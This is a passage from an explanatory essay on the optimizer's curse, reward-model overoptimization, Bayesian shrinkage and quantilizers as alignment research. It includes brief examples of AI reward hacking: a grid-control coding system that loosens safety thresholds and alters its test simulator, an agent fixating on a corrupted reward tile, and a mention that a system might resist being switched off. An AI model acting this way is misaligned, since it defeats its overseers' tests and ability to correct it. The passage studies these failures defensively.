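Suppose the base model's answer scores above t with probability 1/t³. A model whose answers score above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises the average score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15. A model whose answers score above a million one time in 100,000 also raises the average by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores instead had a standard normal distribution, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000, because the base model would almost never score above 1,000.

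If true quality is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average quality. Some models can therefore have enormous scores with almost no improvement in quality, and incur only a tiny KL penalty. The theorem does not require the errors to be independent of quality.

It also does not show that training would find such a model. Kwa and colleagues thought training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still improve true quality. They were more worried about systems that hold the KL divergence to a set limit. A bounded score would rule out the problem but could create another. For example, trading profits are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

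Kwa and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality. As β shrinks toward zero, the average true quality of the best model under the penalty grows without limit, provided true quality has no upper bound. The best model multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales the results. Since the score is quality plus error, this factor equals exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). When quality and error are independent, quality therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly with the same penalty.

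The result needs a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of light-tailed. If the errors have exponential tails and β is below a certain value, no best model exists, because some models achieve unlimited scores even after the penalty.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

To find out which theorem might apply in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

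The small model's scores for random sequences looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the texts by Llama. Starling's scores for random sequences included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a standard estimate of the tail was consistent with a light one.

Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, while ordinary texts averaged 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it one time in a hundred would have caused a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Selecting good answers in the ordinary way would have raised the score far more for the same KL divergence.

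These measurements are weak evidence about the errors that matter most. If one text in 100,000 contained a blunder, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85 percent chance of including none. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are now old. The scores also combine quality and error, so a light tail in the scores suggests a light tail in the errors but doesn't prove it.

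If the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger optimization should not have lowered true quality in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, so that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. Reward models' scores usually vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, which also suggests dependence. But Kwa and colleagues leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would have found heavy tails in the open models too.

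## When the prior or the error model is wrong

A chooser who knows how errors behave can correct for blunders, heavy tails and unequal noise. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant therefore call regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and advise "just use Bayes!" They had given the same advice in *Robust Delegation* (2018), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They warned that the Bayesian calculation is often too hard to carry out, and that its answer deserves trust only if the truth is among the hypotheses the prior covers, a condition called realizability.

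Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, argued more broadly that designers should represent all their uncertainty about what people value, including their tendency to be overconfident, rather than give an AI system one best guess to maximize. If they did this well, he wrote, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* tests the idea on a system that knows almost nothing. Let w be the amount that must be added to a plan's proxy score to get its true value. If w is as likely to be positive as negative, it averages zero, and the system maximizes the proxy. Suppose the system also knows that maximizing the proxy is worse than following some default plan. If the default scores 0 and the top plan scores 10, w must be more than 10 points lower for the top plan than for the default, so the system avoids the top plan.

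A commenter objected that the system might then choose a very different plan with a score of 9.9, and that this one fact reveals little about such a plan. Someone conceded in reply that a single bit of information can't help much. Armstrong had also said that finding a good objective would take more information.

Demski withdrew the earlier claim about Bayes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (June 2019), concluding that "It doesn't even beat regressional Goodhart fully." The proof that choosing by posterior mean causes no disappointment on average assumes that the prior and the error model are correct, and Demski saw no reason to expect that of any model a real chooser could use.

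### A posterior computed with the wrong noise

Suppose true values have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten options have precise estimates, with an error standard deviation of 1, and ten have noisy estimates, with an error standard deviation of 3. The chooser thinks the error standard deviation is 1 for all twenty and so halves every estimate, although the noisy ones should shrink by 90 percent.

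| Group | Average highest estimate | Value the chooser expects | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten precise options | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ten noisy options | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

A noisy option wins about 92 percent of the time. Over all cases, the chooser expects the winner to be worth 2.5 on average, but it is worth only 0.6. Ignoring the noisy options would have given 1.09, and using the right error spreads would have given 1.10.

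The chooser's posterior mean is now only a proxy for the correct posterior mean. The two are equal for precise options, but for a noisy option with estimate x, the chooser's figure is too high by 0.4x. These errors average zero over all the options because low estimates offset high ones. However, the chooser picks an option whose error is large and positive, so the optimizer's curse applies to the chooser's posterior means as it does to raw estimates.

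The choice is still better than a random one, which would be worth zero, because the errors are independent of the true values. Adding more noisy options improves the top one, but very slowly. It would take about two thousand noisy options before the top one was worth as much as the best of the ten precise ones.

Small mistakes in the posterior do limited harm. If every posterior mean is within 0.1 of the correct one, choosing the highest loses at most 0.2 of expected value, however many options there are, because the chosen option can look at most 0.1 too good and the best one at most 0.1 too bad. Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty via Approximate Posteriors*, derive bounds on the regret of readers who treat an approximate posterior as exact. In the example with twenty options, no such bound exists because the mistake grows with the estimate.

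### What calibration can repair

Demski's first requirement is calibration. Estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them by raising or lowering all those of a given size. The chooser's estimates in the example fail this test. Options with a posterior mean of 2.4 are worth about 0.5 on average, so someone who had seen many of them would lower the estimate.

Bayesian updating does not guarantee this kind of learning. The chooser's model allows only an error spread of 1, so no amount of evidence can move it to 3, and the chooser can keep making the same overestimate even after seeing it recur. Demski concludes that calibrated learning handles regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian learning does, and notes that some well-calibrated methods are not Bayesian.

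But calibration alone may correct the forecast and not the choice. Suppose the chooser keeps one record for all options, and it shows that options with a posterior mean of 0.5 are really worth 0.36 on average, those with 1.25 are worth 0.64 and those with 2.4 are worth 0.52. These averages are accurate, but each mixes options that have precise estimates with options that have noisy ones. The chooser needs separate records to see that the options with precise estimates are worth their posterior means on average, while those with noisy estimates are worth only a fifth of theirs.

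A record also contains few extreme cases. Demski therefore doubts that calibration can protect against extremal Goodhart, where the proxy fails only at values the chooser has rarely or never seen.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The chooser could include uncertainty about the noise in the model. Suppose the model assumes each option's error spread is equally likely to be 1 or 3. An estimate of 4.9 then raises the probability of the larger spread to 98 percent, and the posterior mean is 0.5, which is about right.

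Now suppose the chooser considers only 1 and 1.5, both of which are wrong. The same estimate raises the chooser's confidence in 1.5 to 88 percent and gives a posterior mean of 1.6, three times too high.

Bayesian reasoning keeps one useful guarantee even when the true model is not among its hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* compares hypotheses to experts whom the reasoner trusts to different degrees. If one expert starts with 1 percent of the trust, the combined forecast gives any sequence of observations at least 1 percent of the probability that this expert gave it. The combined forecast therefore cannot keep losing to the expert indefinitely. This guarantee covers predictions of observations, but beliefs may still swing back and forth forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden quantities may be wrong.

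True values are hidden quantities, so the last of these failures matters most here. Consider two models of the noisy options:

- True values have a spread of 1 and errors a spread of 3.
- True values have a spread of 3 and errors a spread of 1.

Both models predict normally distributed estimates with a variance of 10, so we cannot tell which is right from one estimate per option, even with a million options. But for an estimate of 4.9, the posterior mean is 0.5 under the first model and 4.4 under the second. A second, independent estimate of each option could distinguish the models, because two estimates of the same option differ only through error.

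The chooser in the example would at least notice a problem. If the error spread were 1 throughout, the highest of twenty estimates would average 2.6, and fewer than one list in a hundred would include an estimate as high as 4.9. But the chooser might conclude that true values vary more than expected, which would reduce the shrinkage and make the mistake worse.

### Mixtures of imperfect objectives

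Demski's other argument is that averaging over uncertainty about the objective may not make it safe to maximize. A weighted average of many almost-right objectives is itself only almost right, so if maximizing one such objective is dangerous, maximizing the average may be too. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to think it would never fail.

Maximizing the weighted average of several candidate objectives gives a system only a weak incentive to avoid plans that are terrible by one of them. Suppose the right objective has a weight of 0.3 and the wrong ones share the other 0.7, with each objective scoring plans from 0 to 1. A plan that scores 1 on the right objective and 0.5 on the others averages 0.65. A plan that scores 0 on the right objective and 1 on the others averages 0.7, so the system chooses it.

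Demski roughly calculated that the right objective is guaranteed to influence the choice of plan only if its weight is above one half. With that much weight, a plan that scored 0 on it could never beat a plan that scored 1. Demski added that the real risk is probably smaller, because plausible objectives get their weight from agreeing with the same human judgments and so tend to overlap.

Armstrong made three replies:

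- The set of hypotheses can include the right objective by definition. Armstrong's research defined a person's preferences as the output of a specified procedure for constructing them from observations, so the answer must lie somewhere in a large enough set.
- Designers need not foresee every future problem. They need only define preferences that would recognize a problem when it arose.
- The one-half threshold assumes that value rises steadily with resources. If losing some essential ingredient would be disastrous, the system has a much stronger reason to protect it.

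The third reply changes the example above. If the second plan scored −10 on the right objective instead of 0, its average would be −2.3 and the system would reject it. But this works only if the designers already know such losses are possible and how bad they would be.

Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed, but preferred to look for it in the overlap between objectives learned from the same data. Demski also expected methods that don't assume realizability to be more robust, partly because people may not have an exact objective to find. Armstrong thought it unclear whether added information could eliminate Goodhart effects or only reduce them. The remaining disagreement is about whether a hypothesis set can be made large enough in practice.

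### Priors over priors

A chooser who distrusts a prior can put a prior over several possible priors. The earlier switch from a fixed error spread to even odds on spreads of 1 and 3 applied the same idea to errors, and it corrected a fivefold overestimate because the new layer included the true error model.

The new layer is also a model, with weights that someone had to choose. If those weights are wrong, or if the list of alternatives omits the truth, the posterior means contain new errors, and choosing the option with the highest mean selects for them. One could add a third layer to represent doubts about the second, but it would have the same problem.

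Another reason to doubt that adding layers will help is that averaging over a prior on priors produces one ordinary prior. An extra layer can be a convenient way to include knowledge that the first prior left out, such as the possibility that some estimates are three times as noisy as others. Someone without such knowledge gains nothing from another layer, because the first prior was already their best attempt to describe what they knew.

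### Shrinkage under wrong priors at Meta

Online experiments give a rare chance to measure how much a wrong prior matters. Mudd and colleagues simulated experiments at Meta's scale and kept those with significantly positive results. They then compared the raw estimates of the effects with estimates from ordinary shrinkage, which used one prior for all experiments, and from their hybrid method, which they first described in 2025 and tested more fully in 2026.

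The hybrid method widens the prior for experiments with extreme estimates. In the shrinkage formula, it replaces the prior variance τ² with

((x − m)² + τ²) / 4

The table shows the effect when the prior mean is 0 and both spreads are 1.

| Estimate | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

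The hybrid method subtracts the most, about 0.9, from estimates near 2.2. Above that, it subtracts less as estimates grow, and almost nothing from the largest.

When the prior was correct, ordinary shrinkage was unbiased after selection, as the theory predicts. Mudd and colleagues then made the prior wrong in three ways.

In the first test, the analyst assumed an average effect of zero while the real average was higher. Ordinary shrinkage did best when the real average was close to zero, but it lowered the estimates far too much as the gap grew. The hybrid method did better than ordinary shrinkage when the gap was large, and better than the raw estimates at every gap tested.

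The second test applied a normal prior to true effects that had heavy tails. In the most extreme cases, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction because it shrank real breakthroughs as if they were noise. The hybrid method again beat the raw estimates in every case.

The third involved a hidden selection rule. A company might launch a product change only if both clicks and revenue look good, then estimate the effect on revenue alone. If the two effects are correlated, good results for clicks are evidence of a good effect on revenue, so an analyst who ignores clicks shrinks the revenue estimate too much. The hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage here, but it had a larger average squared error and unnecessarily wide intervals.

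Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, each with about 940 experimental units. The raw estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.28 thousandths on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this difference by 12 percent, to 1.12, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21 percent, to 1.01. According to the 2025 version, 90 percent intervals from all three methods contained between 91 and 92 percent of the repeat results, so shrinkage improved the estimates but not the intervals' reliability.

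These results support using the hybrid method when the prior is doubtful but the noise is well understood. Meta, for example, can calculate a separate error spread for each experiment because assignment is random. The method would do harm in the example with twenty options, where the chooser has the noise wrong. There, the best noisy option's estimate of 4.9 would be mistaken for evidence of a remarkable option and adjusted only to 4.2. Ordinary shrinkage gives 2.4, which is closer to the true value of 0.5. An extreme estimate can mean that the prior is too narrow, which calls for less shrinkage, or that the error model is too narrow, which calls for more.

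### Causes without a track record

A donor comparing ways to influence the distant future can't check the shrinkage by repeating an experiment, as Meta can. Chris Smith, who worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for about two and a half years, argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the Bayesian remedy is usually unworkable for such causes. The remedy may be excellent for an organization with many past estimates and measured results, but few philanthropic programs have either.

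Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with a neat procedure that requires something people don't have, which here is a well-founded prior. When asked for the chance that someone will develop a working computer emulation of a human brain within a lifetime, Smith first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. If success would do a million units of good, the expected value is 100 units under the first answer and 10,000 under the second, so a ranking of causes could depend entirely on which number came to mind.

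Treating every possibility as equally likely does not solve this because, as Smith puts it, "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". Holden Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula, and suggested that intuition can supply the prior. Smith replies that anyone who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation, and that Karnofsky is therefore recommending ordinary critical thinking under a mathematical name.

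Smith would favor options that look good under several different models, consult experts who think differently, and fund projects whose results donors can observe. For example, Smith doubted GiveWell's extrapolation from one unusual deworming study to places with much lighter infections, and thought a survey of experts would favor other health programs.

In the forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, the most persistent critic objected, among other things, that the curse matters only when a donor compares well-understood options with poorly understood ones. Smith answered that every project has its own degree of uncertainty, which nobody knows precisely. This is a good answer, because misjudging the noise is what misleads the chooser with twenty options.

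The critic also argued that Smith's alternatives are open to the same curse. If a donor picks the charity that the most models favor, some of that support will be luck, and the winner will tend to be the luckiest. The critic didn't see what a "good" prior meant if every prior was hard to defend, since every prior was equally hard to attack. The critic also saw no special connection between the curse and Smith's advice to gather information and check several models, because that advice would be just as sensible for judging a charity picked at random.

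Another commenter defended Smith with an example about coins. In a version with ten coins, nine are fair and the tenth is known to land heads 70 percent of the time. The chooser wants the coin most likely to land heads, but believes that every bias is equally likely for each of the nine. After two flips of each coin, any of the nine that landed heads twice has a posterior mean of 75 percent, so the chooser prefers it to the tenth.

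At least one fair coin will do this about 92 percent of the time. The chooser therefore picks the best coin less than 8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a random pick. Adding fair coins makes the result worse. More flips improve it, and with ten flips of each coin, the chooser picks the best one about 60 percent of the time.

The critic replied that this shows only that the prior was bad, and that a sensible person would expect most coins to be nearly fair. That is true of coins, because everyone has experience with them, but nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of cause. The commenter's point was that the proof of zero disappointment holds for any prior, so it cannot show that a particular prior will predict the world accurately.

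GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it adjusts for the optimizer's curse but does not know whether its adjustments are correct, because checking them would require true values that it usually cannot observe. It plans to give more weight to expert opinion, track records and other evidence from outside its models.

Smith's objection is therefore a strong reason to distrust the exact size of a correction for a poorly understood cause, but it doesn't support using the uncorrected estimate instead. Doing so amounts to assuming an extremely wide prior, which is just as hard to justify.

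### Penalizing a long search

In the coin example, the chooser's result gets worse as the list gets longer, which suggests correcting for the length of the list. Roger Dearnaley's *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* proposes such a correction, based on what particle physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. Someone who searches many places for a signal will find some impressive results by chance, so each result needs to meet a higher standard.

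Among 40 options with independent normal errors, about one will be overestimated by two standard deviations or more, so Dearnaley would subtract two standard deviations from every option's estimated value before choosing. For about 200,000 options, Dearnaley would subtract five. The same reasoning gives about 4.4, because an overestimate of more than five standard deviations occurs only once in about 3.5 million cases.

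Only options with a real chance of winning should count toward the number used in the calculation. Dearnaley suggests drawing error bars around all the estimates, counting the options whose bars overlap with the leader's, and repeating the calculation with that smaller number. Options that share a source of error should count for less than independent ones. Dearnaley expects the amount of shared error to be the hardest part to estimate in practice.

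To apply the penalty, the chooser must know both the probability of each hypothesis and how uncertain that probability is. Economists call doubt about the probabilities themselves Knightian uncertainty, in contrast to the known risk of a fair die. Dearnaley argues that the distinction doesn't affect whether to accept a single bet, but does matter when choosing among many.

The penalty is a rough substitute for shrinkage when applied to raw estimates. In the example with twenty options, suppose the chooser knows the two error spreads and subtracts 1.64 standard deviations of error from each estimate, the figure for a list of twenty. The best precise option then scores 0.5 on average and the best noisy one −0.1. A noisy option still ranks first about 36 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when ranking by correct posterior means.

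The penalty makes choices worse when applied to correct posterior means. Suppose the true values and errors both have a spread of 1, and one option has an estimate of 3. Its posterior mean is 1.5, with a spread of 0.71. On a list of 40 options, the penalty would reduce that mean to about 0.1, so the chooser would prefer an option known to be worth 1. The chooser would lose half a unit of expected value because the penalty corrects an overestimate that the shrinkage has already removed.

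When the options are independent and the chooser knows the prior and the error spreads, the number of options doesn't affect how much to shrink each estimate. The number of results searched does matter if the search has hidden evidence, for example when researchers report only the highest of ten averages for one drug, but a correct posterior accounts for that too.

Dearnaley argues for a separate penalty because no real reasoner can compute an exact posterior. Approximations introduce errors, and a longer list of options gives those errors more chances to determine which one ranks first. But calculating the right penalty requires knowing how large the errors tend to be, and a chooser who knows that can instead treat the approximate value as another noisy estimate and shrink it accordingly.

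## Whether the curse justifies stopping short of the maximum

Shrinkage and penalties for long searches may change which option ranks first, but the chooser still takes the top-ranked option. Advocates of mild optimization would instead stop short of the top, for example by picking at random from the best tenth. The optimizer's curse seems to support them, because the option with the highest estimate is overestimated the most on average, and a random pick from the top fraction is overestimated less. They conclude that the random pick is the better choice.

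### Less disappointment and a worse result

Suppose ten options have a prior mean of 0, and the true values and errors both have a spread of 1. The table compares random picks from larger and larger groups of top-ranked options.

| Random pick from | Average estimate | Average true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top option only | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| The top three | 1.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
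| The top five | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| All ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing from the top three reduces the disappointment from 1.09 to 0.75, but it reduces the true value by the same amount, because on average half of any estimate is error and half is true value. Someone who only wanted to avoid disappointment could ignore the estimates and pick any of the ten. Halving the top estimate also removes the disappointment, and it lets the chooser keep the option worth 1.09.

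A system that ranked options without estimating their values would make no forecast, so its results could not fall short of one. If it ranked the ten options in the same order as the chooser who overestimates the selected option by 1.09, it would select the same option and get the same result.

### Why a random mix cannot beat the best posterior mean

Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the options' posterior means, and suppose the chooser picks each option with probability p₁, p₂ and so on. The expected true value of the pick is

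p₁M₁ + p₂M₂ + … ≤ the highest M

The left side is a weighted average, which cannot exceed the largest number in it. The two sides are equal only if every option with a chance of being picked ties for first. The manager's three leading projects have posterior means of $14 million, $13 million and $12 million, so choosing among them at random with equal probability has an expected value of $13 million, $1 million less than choosing the top project.

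If the posterior means are right, this holds for any prior and any error distribution, including heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on the true value. The draw contains no information about the projects, so it cannot add to what the chooser already knows. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a research project on mild optimization, also concludes that a chooser with well-calibrated beliefs about true value should always maximize expected value.

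### When most of the highest estimates are blunders

Mild optimization can help a chooser whose posterior means are wrong. In the earlier model where 1 percent of estimates contain a blunder with a spread of 100, a chooser who doesn't know about the blunders ranks the options by their raw estimates. The results below are for a thousand options.

| Choice | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0.03 |
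| Random pick from the top 10 | 1.0 |
| Random pick from the top 30 | 1.4 |
| Random pick from the top 100 | 1.2 |
| Random pick from the top 500 | 0.6 |
| Highest posterior mean | 2.2 |

The few estimates with large upward blunders make up half of the top 10 but only a twentieth of the top 100, so a random pick from the top tenth usually avoids them. Picking this way does far better than choosing the highest estimate, but it falls well short of choosing the highest posterior mean because it usually selects an option that is only fairly good.

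The best group to pick from here is roughly the top 3 percent. To find that cutoff, the chooser would need to know how common and how large the blunders are, and could use the same knowledge to calculate the posterior means.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports an experiment with a similar structure. A learning system moves around a grid in which one, two or four goal tiles give a reward of 0.9, and another tile appears to give 1 but is worth 0. A standard learning method ended up spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A system that chose at random among high-reward tiles observed about as much reward and received much more true reward, though its results varied more between runs. If such a system picked evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one, it would average 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four, compared with 0.9 for a system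 that knew which tile was corrupt.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The case for mild optimization therefore depends on errors that the chooser cannot model. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer for this situation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it will cause a crash.

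A quantilizer takes a proxy score, a fraction q and a base distribution, such as the plans a person might come up with, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks a plan from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. When q = 1, it samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer.

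Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. (A plan on the boundary may get less than the full increase.) No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If every plan has some hidden cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

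Suppose one plan in a million from the base distribution would be a disaster. A quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent then picks a disaster at most one time in 10,000, even if all the disasters have the highest scores, in which case a maximizer would pick one every time. The designer needs to know that disasters are rare in the base distribution, but does not need to know which plans are disasters or have a prior over the proxy's errors.

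Among all rules that satisfy this bound for every possible cost, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. A rule that made some plan more than 1/q times as likely as before would break the bound if only that plan were costly. Every rule that satisfies the bound must therefore cap each plan's probability at 1/q times its original value, and the quantilizer gets the highest score under this cap by giving the top plans as much probability as it allows.

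Best-of-n sampling, the method that Gao and colleagues studied, has a similar guarantee. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 10 answers therefore raises the expected hidden cost at most tenfold, the same bound as for a quantilizer that uses the top tenth. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10 sampling.

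A limit on KL divergence gives no such protection. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, a model with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 made some answers ten trillion times as likely as before. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 percent has a much larger KL divergence, about 4.6, but cannot make any answer more than a hundred times as likely.

### What the guarantee requires

The bound depends on costs never being negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens when a proxy can be wrong in both directions. Carey assumed that the proxy does not overrate plans from the base distribution by more than a known amount on average, and asked which rule has the best worst-case result:

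- If there is a limit to how much the proxy can underrate a plan, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If there is a limit to how much it can overrate a plan, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the base distribution.
- If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

To see why the quantilizer loses its guarantee in the last case, suppose the proxy's scores are a million too high for the top-scoring half of plans and a million too low for the rest. The errors average zero across the base distribution, but a quantilizer that picks from the top half always gets a plan worth a million less than its score.

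The bound still applies to errors in both directions if underestimates are counted as zero. For a long list of options whose true values and errors both have a spread of 1, the average error counted this way is 0.40. The best guarantee is then an average true value of only 0.37, which comes from picking among the top 40 percent. Such a pick would actually average 0.69, and taking the highest of a thousand estimates would average 2.3. The guarantee is so low because it allows for all the overestimates being concentrated among the highest scores, which is far too pessimistic for ordinary, well-understood noise.

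Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution:

- A car had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward.
- A pinball player had to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counted only points.

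On every task, a system trained to maximize the proxy got a high proxy score and a low true score, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly improved on plain imitation only in the hopping task, where imitating the top 1 percent of demonstrations worked well, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so their success at hopping doesn't confirm the theory. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and learned to imitate it imperfectly.

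The base distribution matters as much as the proxy. In a small numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, one proxy overrates outputs that are rare in the base distribution. Moderate optimization raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. A second proxy overrates an output that is common in the base distribution, and the true reward falls as soon as optimization begins. Staying close to the base distribution does not help if bad options are common there. For example, if the proxy badly overrates 5 percent of base plans, a quantilizer that samples from the top 5 percent may choose only those plans.

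MIRI describes two other weaknesses. The first is repeated choice. If a quantilizer picks from the top tenth ten times in a row, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. That doesn't matter if the harm from each choice simply adds up, because the total is still at most ten times the base level. But a series of ordinary trades could crash a market. To keep the original bound, the quantilizer would have to rank whole sequences of choices, which is much harder.

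The second weakness appears when ordinary actions have very large effects, both good and bad. If people's normal plans cause 100 units of expected harm and 101 units of expected benefit, the plans are worthwhile on balance. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of those plans could cause up to 10,000 units of expected harm, with no guarantee that the benefits would grow too.

### Matching optimization to what is known about the proxy

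The bound alone does not determine q. Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, proposed setting it by how reliable the proxy is known to be. Designers would test the proxy on ordinary plans whose true value they can assess, use the results to estimate the largest average error it could have, and choose the q with the best worst-case result.

Taylor had already worked out a simpler version, in which the designers know only the proxy's average overestimate on the base distribution, counting underrated plans as zero. The table shows the best fraction to use and the average true value it guarantees when the proxy scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

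| Average overestimate on base plans | Best fraction to pick from | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.72 |

A more reliable proxy justifies stronger selection. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski finds this property appealing and takes it as a reason to doubt that imperfect knowledge of the objective could ever make unlimited optimization safe.

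Gillen's version replaces the single average with a probability distribution over each plan's value and a tested limit on how poorly those probabilities predict the value of ordinary plans. The best rule is often still a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the very highest-scoring plans because their values are too uncertain.

The average overestimate across ordinary plans is hard to measure because it can depend on errors too rare to show up in a test. Suppose the proxy overrates one plan in 100,000 by 1,000 points and is accurate otherwise. The average overestimate is 0.01, but a test of 10,000 plans has about a 90 percent chance of missing all the overrated ones. If the designers concluded that the average was 0.001, they would pick from the top 0.33 percent and expect an average true value of at least 2.72. With the actual average of 0.01, the guaranteed minimum would be about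 zero.

Some critics object more generally that mild optimization only weakens the curse. Picking from the top tenth still favors overestimated plans, and a powerful enough search could still end badly if nothing limits the damage. They also doubt that a system can optimize weakly enough to be safe and still do much better than chance. A quantilizer does limit expected harm, to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however well it searches. But this limit is useful only if the base distribution's expected harm is small compared with q. If a 1 percent quantilizer isn't capable enough, its operators will be tempted to try 0.1 percent, which allows ten times as much harm, and they may see nothing go wrong until q is already too small.

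*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an intermediate amount of optimization is best. In one example, a coding system runs an energy grid and aims to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator meant to test its code. Random changes would be unlikely to cause such harm, because even getting a change accepted takes some skill.

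Their model has a theorem for each side of this trade-off. The first is that a sufficiently capable system that maximizes its proxy does worse than an untrained one unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information about what they want. This theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, or only about a group of similar ones, so the task may be easier in practice. The second, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that even a small amount of information can produce a proxy that beats the untrained system when optimization is weak enough. It shows only that a suitable proxy and strength of optimization exist, so designers can't use it to determine whether their own proxy qualifies or when to stop optimizing.

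Designers who can't calculate in advance how strongly to optimize might find out by trial. Neth calls this "chill optimization", which means optimizing the best available proxy, stopping if things start getting worse, and then looking for a better proxy. Designers only need to notice whether true value is rising or falling. Unlike a random pick from the top few, this rule uses new evidence, so it can improve on the original posterior means. But Neth points out that the harm may be delayed or hard to see, that something else may have caused it, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

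### Opponents who respond to the rule

Randomness has a clearer advantage when others can manipulate the estimates. Demski argues that overcoming adversarial Goodhart, where other people or systems exploit the proxy, seems to require randomness, as many games do.

Suppose one of the manager's ten proposals is a fraud worth nothing. Its promoter knows the manager's rule, can see the other nine estimates and can give the fraud any estimate. If the manager's choice of rank is predictable, whether it is the highest or the second-highest, the promoter can put the fraud at that rank and the manager gets nothing. If the manager picks at random from the top five, the fraud has at most a one-in-five chance of being chosen, and the chosen project is worth at least $9.8 million on average. That is only slightly more than the $9 million average from picking at random among all ten.

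This is consistent with the proof that a random mix cannot beat the highest posterior mean, because the proof assumes a fixed list of estimates, whereas the promoter changes the list in response to the manager's rule. Demski accepts that a Bayesian could include the promoter in the model, but says that representing uncertainty about the objective is not enough to do this.

A commenter on Demski's essay who had studied the problem in public policy suggested that combining several measures can also help. The protection need not be perfect, as long as it makes cheating harder than doing the real work.

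Tests with weak optimization may not reveal this kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* notes that an opponent has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy, and that the system's own search may not create opponents until that search is powerful. It concludes that quantilization is appealing in some ways but "leaves a lot to be desired."
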